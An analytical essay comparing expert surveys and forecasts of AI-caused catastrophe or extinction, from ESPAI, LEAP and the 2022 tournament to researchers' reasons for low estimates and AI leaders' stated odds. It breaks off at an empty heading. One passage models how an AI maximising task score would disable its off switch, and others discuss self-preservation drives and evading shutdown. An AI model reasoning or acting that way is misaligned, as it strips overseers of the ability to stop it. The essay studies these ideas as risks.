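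Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ to doubt that this happened. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels they must write a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. She also asks whether 10% means less than 2% if 5% means less than 1%, and what 50% would then mean. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the extreme effect only once, and nobody has shown that answers given as odds are more reliable than ordinary ones.

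She adds that further thought doesn't seem to bring estimates down. People who had thought a lot about the subject would have had more opportunity to compare the risk with that of lightning strikes and other rare events, yet their estimates were similar to other people's or somewhat higher. This is weak evidence at best, because they may have thought about the subject a lot because they were already worried.

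Her first argument works well against the idea that people who gave the typical answer of 5% really believe the chance is one in a million, but less well near the 5% threshold. One commenter on the AI Impacts announcement guessed that many people wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". After an hour's thought, such people might settle on 2% or 3%, which would change the median only slightly but could move many answers into the low group. The share below 5% is therefore less reliable than the conclusion that many researchers see a real risk.

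### Objections to the questions

Dietterich's main complaint was that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

The objection is valid for the five-outcome question, which supplies the 42% and assumes that HLMI will exist. But the extinction questions don't include that assumption, and the responses to them didn't show a larger unworried group. Answers of 10% or more were more common on the general version than on the five-outcome question. The questions differ in other ways too, so the assumption may still have had some effect, but it can't be the main source of the higher answers.

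Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that it left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when it would exist. He thought this vagueness distracted from more urgent problems.

One version of the extinction question names a cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median answer to it was 10% instead of 5%. The question gives very little detail about how this would happen, and a full scenario with dates and capabilities might produce different answers. A single detailed scenario would also cover only one of the ways things could go wrong, so a low probability for it would not imply a low estimate of the total risk.

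Grace also concedes in the FAQ that the questions combine extinction with other permanent disasters. Some respondents wrote comments about risks other than extinction, so it isn't clear how much probability they gave to the death of every human. The share of respondents who would put extinction alone below 5% could be well above 42%.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully, and pointed out that they did not have to back up their predictions. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She defends the survey by saying that people often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, which the survey disproved, and that policymakers have to rely on somebody's guesses about the future anyway.

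Answers given without much thought still belong in a count of unworried researchers, since developers can act on hunches. But those hunches may not last. Someone who wrote 2% after a few seconds' thought could change their mind before a training run, when their own decision depended on the answer. The survey is therefore a better record of first reactions than of what the same people would believe at that point.

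Some critics also suspected the organisers' motives. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human existence. Grace answers that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce bias to please a funder. She has also written a piece setting out arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. The survey's questions and anonymous answers are public, so sceptics can check them for themselves.

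### Answers from October 2023

The respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT launched, and they misjudged some of what came next. They estimated when an AI system, given a list of famous open problems in mathematics, would be able to solve one with no further human help. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected this about 20 years after AI could write a bestselling novel, which they expected around 2030. That implies a date of about 2050, much later than AI actually began to solve long-open problems.

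This misjudgement is a reason to be cautious about using the same people's low risk estimates as forecasts. It doesn't show that the estimates were too low, because people can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that the result will be safe.

It is also unclear how the surprise has changed the number of people with low estimates. Some researchers may have considered the danger small because they thought powerful AI was far away, and that reason is now weaker. Others may have become less worried after watching AI solve famous problems without a disaster. Faster progress doesn't necessarily shrink the unworried group. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents came to expect HLMI much sooner, yet fewer of them gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance.

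## What forecasting panels and newer expert surveys add

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more recent answers than ESPAI. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and regularly puts new questions to the same group of experts. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) within five years.

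The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe, under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the medians are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the medians for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

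This event only partly overlaps with an extinction-level outcome. It includes a disaster that killed 15% of people, even if civilisation recovered, but excludes a permanent loss of human power in which few people died.

The institute's summary gives medians but not the spread between experts, so it only puts limits on how many can have given low figures. In the slow scenario, at least half of the experts put the probability by 2100 at 2% or less. In the rapid scenario, at least half put it at 10% or more, so at most half can have put it below 5%. An expert's overall forecast should lie between their answers for the two scenarios, so the panel's overall median for 2100 should be between 2% and 10%, and could be above or below 5%.

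Experts probably differ widely on how likely an AI catastrophe is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the panel's first waves, found that disagreement between the 339 experts accounted for about half of the variance in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A quarter of the experts forecast that drugs discovered by AI would make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter forecast 10% or less. Those questions were not about catastrophe, but it would be surprising if the same experts agreed closely on a harder subject.

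The median of 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, means that many of the experts were willing to answer in fractions of a percent. Rounding to whole numbers therefore seems to be less of a problem here than in ESPAI, where it makes the lowest answers hard to interpret.

Forecasters who considered a catastrophe unlikely did not think AI was harmless. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. An AI developer who gives a low figure for that reason is relying on someone to stop dangerous projects, which may include the developer's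 own.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a disaster caused by AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a smaller share considered the other dangers substantial on their own. An expert who counts an AI-assisted pandemic as a pandemic rather than an AI catastrophe could therefore give AI a lower figure than a colleague who expects the same events.

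### Doubting the arrival and doubting the danger

People can give a low forecast because they doubt that powerful AI will come or that it would be dangerous. A single overall probability cannot separate these reasons, but asking about slow and rapid progress separately can. In a simplified version with only two scenarios, if *q* is the probability of rapid progress, and *r* and *s* are the probabilities of catastrophe under rapid and slow progress, the overall forecast is *qr* + (1 − *q*)*s*. These two invented forecasters reach the same total in different ways.

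| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress (*q*) | 5% | 50% |
| Catastrophe if progress is rapid (*r*) | 20% | 2% |
| Catastrophe if progress is slow (*s*) | 0% | 0% |
| Overall forecast | 1% | 1% |

If rapid progress arrives, Forecaster A's estimate rises to 20% and Forecaster B's to 2%. A developer that has just trained a system as good as the best humans can no longer doubt that such systems will come, so Forecaster A's reason for calm would disappear at about the time it became possible to build something dangerous. Forecaster B's reason would remain. The number of people like Forecaster B therefore matters more for predicting who would still be unworried when the decision came.

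At least half of the experts gave a 10% or higher chance of catastrophe, as LEAP defines it, by 2100 in the rapid scenario, so at most half can be like Forecaster B.

The separation is incomplete because the scenarios only describe AI in 2030. Progress could be slow until then and powerful AI could still arrive in 2045, so the slow-scenario forecasts for 2100 include some risk from later systems. The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, better shows how much experts doubt that powerful AI will ever come. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation,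 at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast for the year of that agreement, if it happened, was 2050.

If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving, doubt about whether it will arrive can explain only a small part of a low catastrophe estimate. Suppose catastrophe requires AGI and someone puts the risk at 10% if AGI comes. Multiplying by 80% lowers the total only to 8%. The total falls below 5% only if the risk given AGI is below 6.25%. Doubt about when AGI will arrive has a larger effect on forecasts for 2030 or 2050.

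It is unclear how likely the panel considers the rapid scenario. In the first wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of panel members would judge the world at the end of 2030 to be closest to it. This figure can't be used for *q* because it is a forecast of a vote, and someone could be nearly certain of that result while still thinking the scenario itself very unlikely.

One measure of progress has moved faster than the panel expected. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would take. When the eighth wave opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. One benchmark isn't enough to establish which scenario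 we are in, but experts whose forecasts were low because they expected slow progress have some reason to move towards the forecasts they gave for rapid progress.

A smaller project suggests that faster progress would not persuade every sceptic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 participants chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Most of the disagreement did not depend on anything the participants could expect to observe by 2030. If the sceptics had mainly doubted that AI would soon become powerful, the next few years of progress should have mattered more to them. Because the group was small and selected for disagreement, the project cannot show how common such deep scepticism is.

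### Differences between professions

The panel's first three waves showed no systematic difference between professions. The institute compared 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, two groups at a time, on each question that measured AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

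This finding does not cover catastrophe. The early waves asked about the pace of AI progress, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects. The institute first asked the panel the catastrophe questions in 2026. Economists and AI engineers could expect the same capabilities in 2030 and still disagree about whether those capabilities would be dangerous.

The industry group is also a poor substitute for frontier developers. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. If half of those 20 thought the danger negligible, a comparison of whole professions would hardly show it.

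### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe in almost the same terms four years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages of forecasting and discussion. The participants were 80 experts, only some of whom specialized in AI, and 89 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in the past.

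Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the AI experts' median forecasts were a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. In both groups, the figure for extinction was less than a third of the figure for catastrophe.

The median estimate for extinction among AI experts in the tournament was 3%, so at least half of them answered 3% or lower. In ESPAI, where the questions also covered permanent loss of human power, fewer than half of the respondents answered below 5%. The difference in wording may explain much of this gap, because someone who thinks AI could take control without killing everyone would give a lower answer in the tournament than in ESPAI.

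LEAP's experts might also consider extinction less likely than catastrophe. If they considered it a quarter as likely, as the medians for the tournament's AI experts suggest, the 10% figure for rapid progress would correspond to about 2.5% for extinction. Most of the panel could then have low estimates of extinction even in the rapid scenario. This rough calculation uses a ratio from a different group of people and again leaves out permanent loss of power.

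In the tournament, seven of the experts and superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. The middle 90% of the remaining answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. An estimate near the bottom of that range and an estimate of 4% are both low, but they differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

It's unclear whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a track record on questions about human extinction. The AI specialists knew more about the technology, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks. The choice of experts can also change the result greatly. In February 2026, 59 leaders of the AI safety community estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.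 Their median answer was 25%, and nobody answered below 5%.

The framing effect that Karger and colleagues found among the public may also have influenced the tournament's small figures. The organisers gave participants a list of earlier forecasts and surveys, which may have pulled their answers towards those numbers.

### Experts on AI harms

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reported higher probabilities of catastrophe, mainly because it used a much lower threshold for what counts as one. Its 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that companies and governments took no additional measures.

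The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, experts divided 100 points for each risk between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was in 2025–2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or caused a global loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the most severe level.

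An expert could therefore give a 20% chance of catastrophe because of expensive cyberattacks and still consider human extinction almost impossible. LEAP used the same $100 billion threshold for its smaller harm event, which the median expert thought more likely than not by 2050. LEAP's own catastrophe would involve about 800 million deaths, compared with the Delphi study's threshold of a million.

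The 10% figures are also means. If four-fifths of the experts answered zero and the rest answered 50%, the mean would be 10%.

The participants probably included few people who dismiss AI risk. Nearly all had at least two years of experience working on it, some had nominated themselves, and each rated the severity of risks only in their own area of expertise. Nine worked for a frontier AI company. The study is good evidence that specialists in AI harms expect serious trouble soon, but it doesn't show how many people able to build advanced AI think an extinction-level outcome is unlikely.

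### Worries without probabilities

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Because the question allowed only one answer, the 3% leaves out researchers who worry about existential risk but worry more about something else.

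Respondents were asked to name one worry, so the 3% is not the share who think the risk is high. Someone in the other 97% may put the risk of extinction at 10% but worry more about job losses that seem certain. In separate categories, another 4% named the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI, and 1% named the disempowerment of humans. Together the three cover at most about 8% of respondents, because one answer could count in more than one category. Only 1.4% said that nothing about AI worried them.

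O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left out probabilities. They argue that surveys such as ESPAI treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and so hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Asking people to describe their concerns in their own words avoids suggesting an answer, and the responses show that extinction is not what most researchers think of first. But a researcher who says "misinformation" could put the chance of extinction at zero or at 20%, so the responses can't be used to count how many researchers give extinction a low probability.

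Doubt about powerful AI seems to go with less concern. Among respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who considered it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That is compatible with the 80% in LEAP, because a researcher can expect AGI to arrive by a different route.

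Respondents at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This could mean that low estimates of the chance of catastrophe are more common in industry, but the question covered every kind of AI risk.

Non-response bias could be larger here than in ESPAI. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and offered no payment. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis includes only 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. More than three-quarters of them worked in universities or research organisations. The answers date from June and July 2024, although the first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices*, came out in 2025 and the paper a year later.

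### Which results can be compared

The table includes the ESPAI question with a 100-year limit, because its time horizon is closest to those of the other long-range forecasts.

| Population | Date of answers | Event | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | Human extinction or similar permanent disempowerment from AI | 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
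| Superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.35%, 5%, 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | The same catastrophe | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | May–June 2026 | The same catastrophe | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
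| LEAP experts, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | The same catastrophe | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Specialists in AI harms (Delphi study) | September–November 2025 | Over a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
| Authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | None; respondents named their greatest worry | None | 3% named existential risk |

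The last two rows can't be compared with any of the others. The tournament's experts and superforecasters can be compared directly, because they answered the same questions over the same months. The ESPAI median is roughly comparable with the tournament's extinction figures, although ESPAI also included permanent disempowerment.

The catastrophe forecasts from the tournament and LEAP use nearly the same definition, but the tournament did not ask people to assume slow or rapid progress. Its AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which is higher than LEAP's median even for rapid progress. The LEAP experts therefore seem less worried, although AI advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2026. This may reflect who was asked rather than a change of mind, because LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's figure comes from AI experts alone. To measure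 a change of mind, the institute would have to ask the same people again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers this the main advantage of a repeated panel, since it can help separate changes of opinion from noise.

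## Which researchers give low estimates, and why

Low estimates were common at every level of seniority in the 2023 ESPAI survey. Grace and colleagues report the share of each group who put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more. The rest of each group gave low estimates, meaning below 5%.

| Group | Gave under 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 42% |
| At least 100 citations | 38% |
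| At least 1,000 citations | 41% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 44% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 41% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 42% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 45% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 46% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 49% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 52% |

People with at least 20 years in their field are the only group here in which a majority (52%) gave low estimates. They may have seen earlier predictions about AI fail, or work in older specialities where powerful AI seems further away. The paper doesn't give the size of each group, so the 52% could be based on few answers. If it came from 100 people, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

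### Employer, region and amount of thought

Researchers in industry and academia had the same median estimate, 5%, for an "extremely bad" outcome and on the extinction questions. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about an "extremely good" outcome, with a median of 12.75% compared with 10% for academics.

People who took their first degree in Asia look more worried than others on some questions but not on all. Their median on the extinction questions was 10%, and they also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. But on the five-outcome question, their median for "extremely bad" was the usual 5%, and their median for "extremely good" was 15%, higher than in other regions.

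Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 9% to the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little.

The paper's figures for the same comparison on the five-outcome question contradict each other. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives the first group a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% answered above 10%. The 71% also conflicts with the survey's total, because these two groups would supply about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents who gave 10% or more, leaving almost none among the 970 or so respondents outside these groups.

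Two swapped figures in the first table could explain this. In that table, 41% of the people who had thought a lot gave an "extremely good" outcome more than a 10% chance. If this 41% was swapped with the 71% for "extremely bad", and "more than 10%" means "at least 10%", the shares would fit the medians. Of the two groups together, 38% would then have given "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, the same share as in the whole survey. The difference between people who had thought a lot and those who had thought a little would shrink to 41% against 34%.

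That correction is a guess, so neither version is safe to rely on until someone checks it against the survey's anonymous answers. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes open-source code that anyone can use to analyse those answers.

### Tools and agents

ESPAI recorded how worried researchers were but not the reasons for their answers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.

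Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. About 10% responded. Of the 111 participants, 87 reached the final third of the survey.

Field based the questions on transcripts of 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to worrying about AI, then turned the top nine into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

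| Statement | Agreed | Industry mean | Academic mean | Safety researchers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
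| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.36 | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

The industry figures come from very few people. Field reports that 16.3% of respondents worked in industry, which would be 18 of the 111. But the career percentages match whole numbers of people only if about 86 answered that question, which would mean 14 worked in industry. With groups this small, the gap of 0.30 between industry and academia on whether risks are overstated could easily be due to chance. The gap between academics and safety researchers is far too large to be due to chance, even though only seven or eight safety researchers took part.

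Nobody in this survey gave a probability, so it can't show how many had low estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% may call it overstated because others say 50%. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

Field found that people who thought AI would remain a tool without goals were also more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI off. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. People with the opposing perspective, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tend to expect AI to develop drives for self-preservation and to be concerned about catastrophe. These perspectives also varied with whether respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement that we can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8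 for those who wanted nobody ever to build it.

Many people probably hold some beliefs from each cluster, because the links between beliefs within a cluster can be weak. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

### The main reasons for low estimates

**Human-level AI is far off.** Current methods are still improving but may reach a limit, as many technologies have. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI. If the dangerous systems will use methods that nobody has invented yet, safety research done now may be useless to the people who build them. Many ESPAI respondents may have reasoned similarly. Most respondents considered the problem in Stuart Russell's argument important, but AI Impacts reports that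 only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

The reply is that being far off doesn't make a danger smaller, except by allowing more time to prepare. ESPAI's five-outcome question is conditional on HLMI existing and sets no deadline, so believing that HLMI is a century away shouldn't lower a respondent's estimate of the risk much. It is also uncertain that HLMI is far off. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and AI has since solved long-open mathematical problems much earlier than they forecast. One of Field's respondents argued that language models lacked the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge, but that argument no longer holds.

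**AI systems will have no goals of their own.** Humans want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and nothing similar has shaped AI. A system can be highly intelligent without wanting anything, and customers have good reason to prefer one that does what they ask. ESPAI respondents partly shared this view. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median answer below 50%.

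Russell's argument applies even to an AI that has no desires and is only carrying out a task someone else set. If an objective mentions only some of the variables a system optimises over, the system will often push the others to extreme values when that improves the result even slightly. A system told only to maximise a factory's output would take all the water in the local river if more water meant more output.

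It is much less certain that this describes real systems. A model trained to be helpful may pursue its tasks only moderately hard, and may have learned a lot about what people want from rivers. But companies already sell AI agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, so "AI is just a tool" is less reassuring than it was for a program that answered one question at a time.

**People can switch AI off.** AI runs on chips in data centres that people own, power and maintain. Early systems that misbehave will probably do so clumsily, so engineers will have a chance to stop them and learn what went wrong.

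A system with a task to finish may have a reason to prevent its operators from switching it off. Suppose it scores 1 for finishing the task and 0 for failing, and that operators will stop it before it finishes with probability *s* unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch lowers its expected score by *c*, which includes the risk of getting caught. Its expected score is then 1 − *s* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it disables it, so a system that maximises its expected score will disable the switch whenever *s* is greater than *c*. Developers could try to change this calculation by training systems to accept being stopped, and the disagreement is then about how reliably such training works.

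Operators also have to notice that something is wrong. Grace and colleagues found that 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. If hospitals and banks depended on a system, its owners might hesitate to stop it when they only suspected a problem.

Field's statement is that we can "always" turn AI off, so a researcher can reject it and still give a low estimate. Someone who thinks turning AI off would work 99 times out of 100 should disagree with the statement but might still put the risk of catastrophe under 1%.

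**Society will adapt.** On this view, AI will improve in steps, and the first serious accidents will harm far fewer people than an extinction-level disaster would. Governments will respond with rules and companies with better engineering, as they did after aircraft and car accidents. An extinction-level outcome would require all these defences to fail, including ones that don't exist yet. Field did not ask about this reason, but some of the LEAP experts gave it.

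Adaptation depends on having enough time and on early failures being visible. ESPAI respondents thought there would probably be time. According to AI Impacts, they gave a median 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, rising to 60% within 30 years. They also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, such as tenfold, within those first two years. Someone could therefore consider rapid change very dangerous and still give a low estimate of catastrophe. If they believed that catastrophe could happen only after a jump to such machines within two years, and gave the jump a 10% chance and disaster after it a 40% chance, their total would be 4%.

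Someone can reach a low estimate without being confident in any of the four reasons. Suppose catastrophe requires powerful AI to arrive, to pursue harmful goals, to escape shutdown and to overwhelm society's defences. If each step has a 45% chance given the steps before it, the total is about 4%. But 45% may be too low for the last two steps, because a system capable enough to pursue a harmful plan competently is also more likely to evade shutdown, and a system that evades shutdown is more likely to defeat society's other defences. If the last two chances were 80%, the total would be about 13%.

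### Does learning about safety research raise estimates?

Field's less worried respondents tended to know less about AI safety research. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Of the respondents familiar with it, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

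Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research rather than from disagreeing with it. Many respondents didn't know it, since 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. If ignorance lowers estimates, the number of unworried researchers should fall as the arguments spread.

The other explanation is that the people who study the subject were already worried about it. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines. This self-selection is partly built into Field's sample, because most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people working on AI safety. Their average of 1.29 on the statement about turning AI off means none of them can have agreed with it. They were probably all familiar with scalable oversight, so leaving them out would raise the 15%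 to about 22%, which is still well below 41% but would represent only three or four people.

The link between familiarity and concern was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, and ESPAI's 20-year veterans gave low estimates more often than average. A sceptic could argue from these two results that worry comes from ignorance of engineering, but the same objection applies, since people who doubt the risk may be more likely to choose engineering and stay in it.

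The survey included a small experiment to test whether reading warnings about AI changes people's views. Field randomly gave each participant one of four passages. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to establish that the passages had any effect. With only about 22 people per passage, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is very different from knowing a subject well.

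Longer exposure to the arguments doesn't always make people worry. Most superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still gave very low estimates after months of discussion with AI experts. Ignorance probably explains some low estimates, especially among researchers who have never heard the arguments, but it can't explain the superforecasters' estimates. A study that randomly assigned places on a long AI safety course, and surveyed the same researchers before and after, would test how far ignorance explains low estimates much better than another comparison of people who had already chosen what to read.

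## What company leaders and staff have said

Few people can order a training run at a frontier AI developer, and several of them have spoken publicly about how likely a disaster is. Their statements are the most direct public evidence of what people able to build frontier AI think, but they are harder to compare than survey answers because each leader chooses which disaster to discuss and most avoid numbers.

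### Leaders who have given numbers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given several estimates of the risk from AI. At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". He gave no timeframe. "Really, really badly" could include a disaster that most people survive, but TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described that outcome as a "society-ending disaster".

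Amodei's other figures are for different events, so the differences between them are poor evidence that he has grown more worried. In 2023 he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong, according to Fortune (2023). His 10 to 25%, which *Making Sense of the Death Race* on the If Anyone Builds It website also quotes, was for a civilisation-level catastrophe. He may not put human extinction above 5%. If he considers extinction a quarter as likely as catastrophe, as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament did, his estimate for extinction would be roughly 2.5 to 6%.

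In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers work and how well societies govern them. He therefore rejects the idea behind such numbers, that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

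A leader can hold this view and still give a high estimate of the overall risk. Suppose the risk is 1% if developers are careful and 49% if they are careless, and that both are equally likely. The overall risk is then 25%. A leader who is sure that their own company is careful may give that figure when asked, but treat their next model as a 1% risk when deciding whether to train it.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, is the other head of a frontier developer whose p(doom) has been widely reported. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Musk's figure between 10% and 20%, but doesn't say what he counts as doom or what period the estimate covers. In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would "most likely" be good, which is compatible with any chance of a bad outcome below 50%.

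The lists of p(doom) estimates that circulate online need checking. For example, they often include "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who said this in a 2011 interview on the discussion site LessWrong. The question was about badly done AI, and his answer covered only extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. His estimate is weak evidence of what he believes now, and it doesn't apply to well-built AI.

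### Leaders who have used only words

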